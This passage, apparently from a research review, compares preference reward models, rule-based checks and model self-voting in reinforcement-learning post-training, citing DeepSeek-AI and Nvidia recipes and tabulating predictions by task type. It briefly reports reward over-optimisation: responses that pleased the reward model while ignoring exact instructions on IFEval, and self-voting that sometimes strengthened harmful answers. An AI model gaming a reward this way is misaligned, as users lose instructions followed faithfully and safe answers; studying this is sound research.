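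They removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from the preference stage because a reward model judges these answers less reliably than a rule or a test does. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the score on the 2025 AIME by 2%. The difference is small for a 30-question exam, but it is consistent with DeepSeek-AI's experience.

The preference stage still improved performance on mathematics and programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter, less repetitive responses, which leave more room to finish a problem within the length limit. The reward model scored only the final summary, unless a response reached the length limit before finishing its reasoning. In that case, it usually gave the unfinished text a low score. A preference reward can therefore improve reasoning performance even if the reward model cannot recognise correct reasoning.

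Preference and correctness conflicted on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Scores fell after the preference stage. The team suggests that the reward model gave high scores to responses with qualities people like, even when those responses did not follow an instruction exactly. The next stage rewarded following such instructions, and the finished 8B model scored 90.2%, compared with 70.8% before reinforcement learning.

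DeepSeek-AI could limit over-optimisation by using preference rewards late and briefly, while Nvidia's order lets later stages repair some of the damage. Neither team compared the two orders directly. Both relied on reference answers or test suites for mathematics and programming. Their recipes therefore support keeping preference rewards away from problems with checkable answers, but not replacing answer keys with the model's own votes.

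### Predictions by type of task

The four cells suggest which reward should do better on a given task, but the one large comparison of reward models gives reason to doubt simple rules. In the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment, human labels did better in mathematics, even though self-generated rewards have their best results there. Human labels may have done better because people can check many mathematics problems if they have the time.

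In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies above compares the rewards on that kind of task.

| Type of task | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with short answers, within the model's ability | Voting beats a small reward model | Partly tested: one 3B reward model, comparing updates before training |
| Traits that people judge poorly, such as an author's gender | The model's own labels beat human judgement | Tested for labels, but not with reinforcement learning |
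| Private or unusual preferences | Human comparisons win | Partly tested: the model's own labels did no better than guessing on the sun poems |
| Facts that changed after pretraining | Informed raters win | Untested |
| Misconceptions common in the pretraining text | Both fail without an outside check | Untested |
| Requests that a model should refuse | Human comparisons win | Partly tested: voting sometimes strengthened harmful answers, with no preference-trained model for comparison |
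| Choosing between research proposals | Experts win if they discuss their disagreements | Partly tested: models judged proposals, but nobody trained on the judgements |
| Proofs that raters cannot follow | A formal check wins, and voting beats raters only where the model is usually right | Untested |

To test this directly, researchers could take problems with known answers, collect ratings and votes on the same responses, and sort the problems into the four cells before training. They could then train one policy on each reward and measure accuracy separately on new problems of each kind. The bottom-left cell, which contains problems that people reliably get wrong, would be the most informative. If training on the model's own judgements improved accuracy there, the improvement would be hard to explain as the model repeating what people would say.
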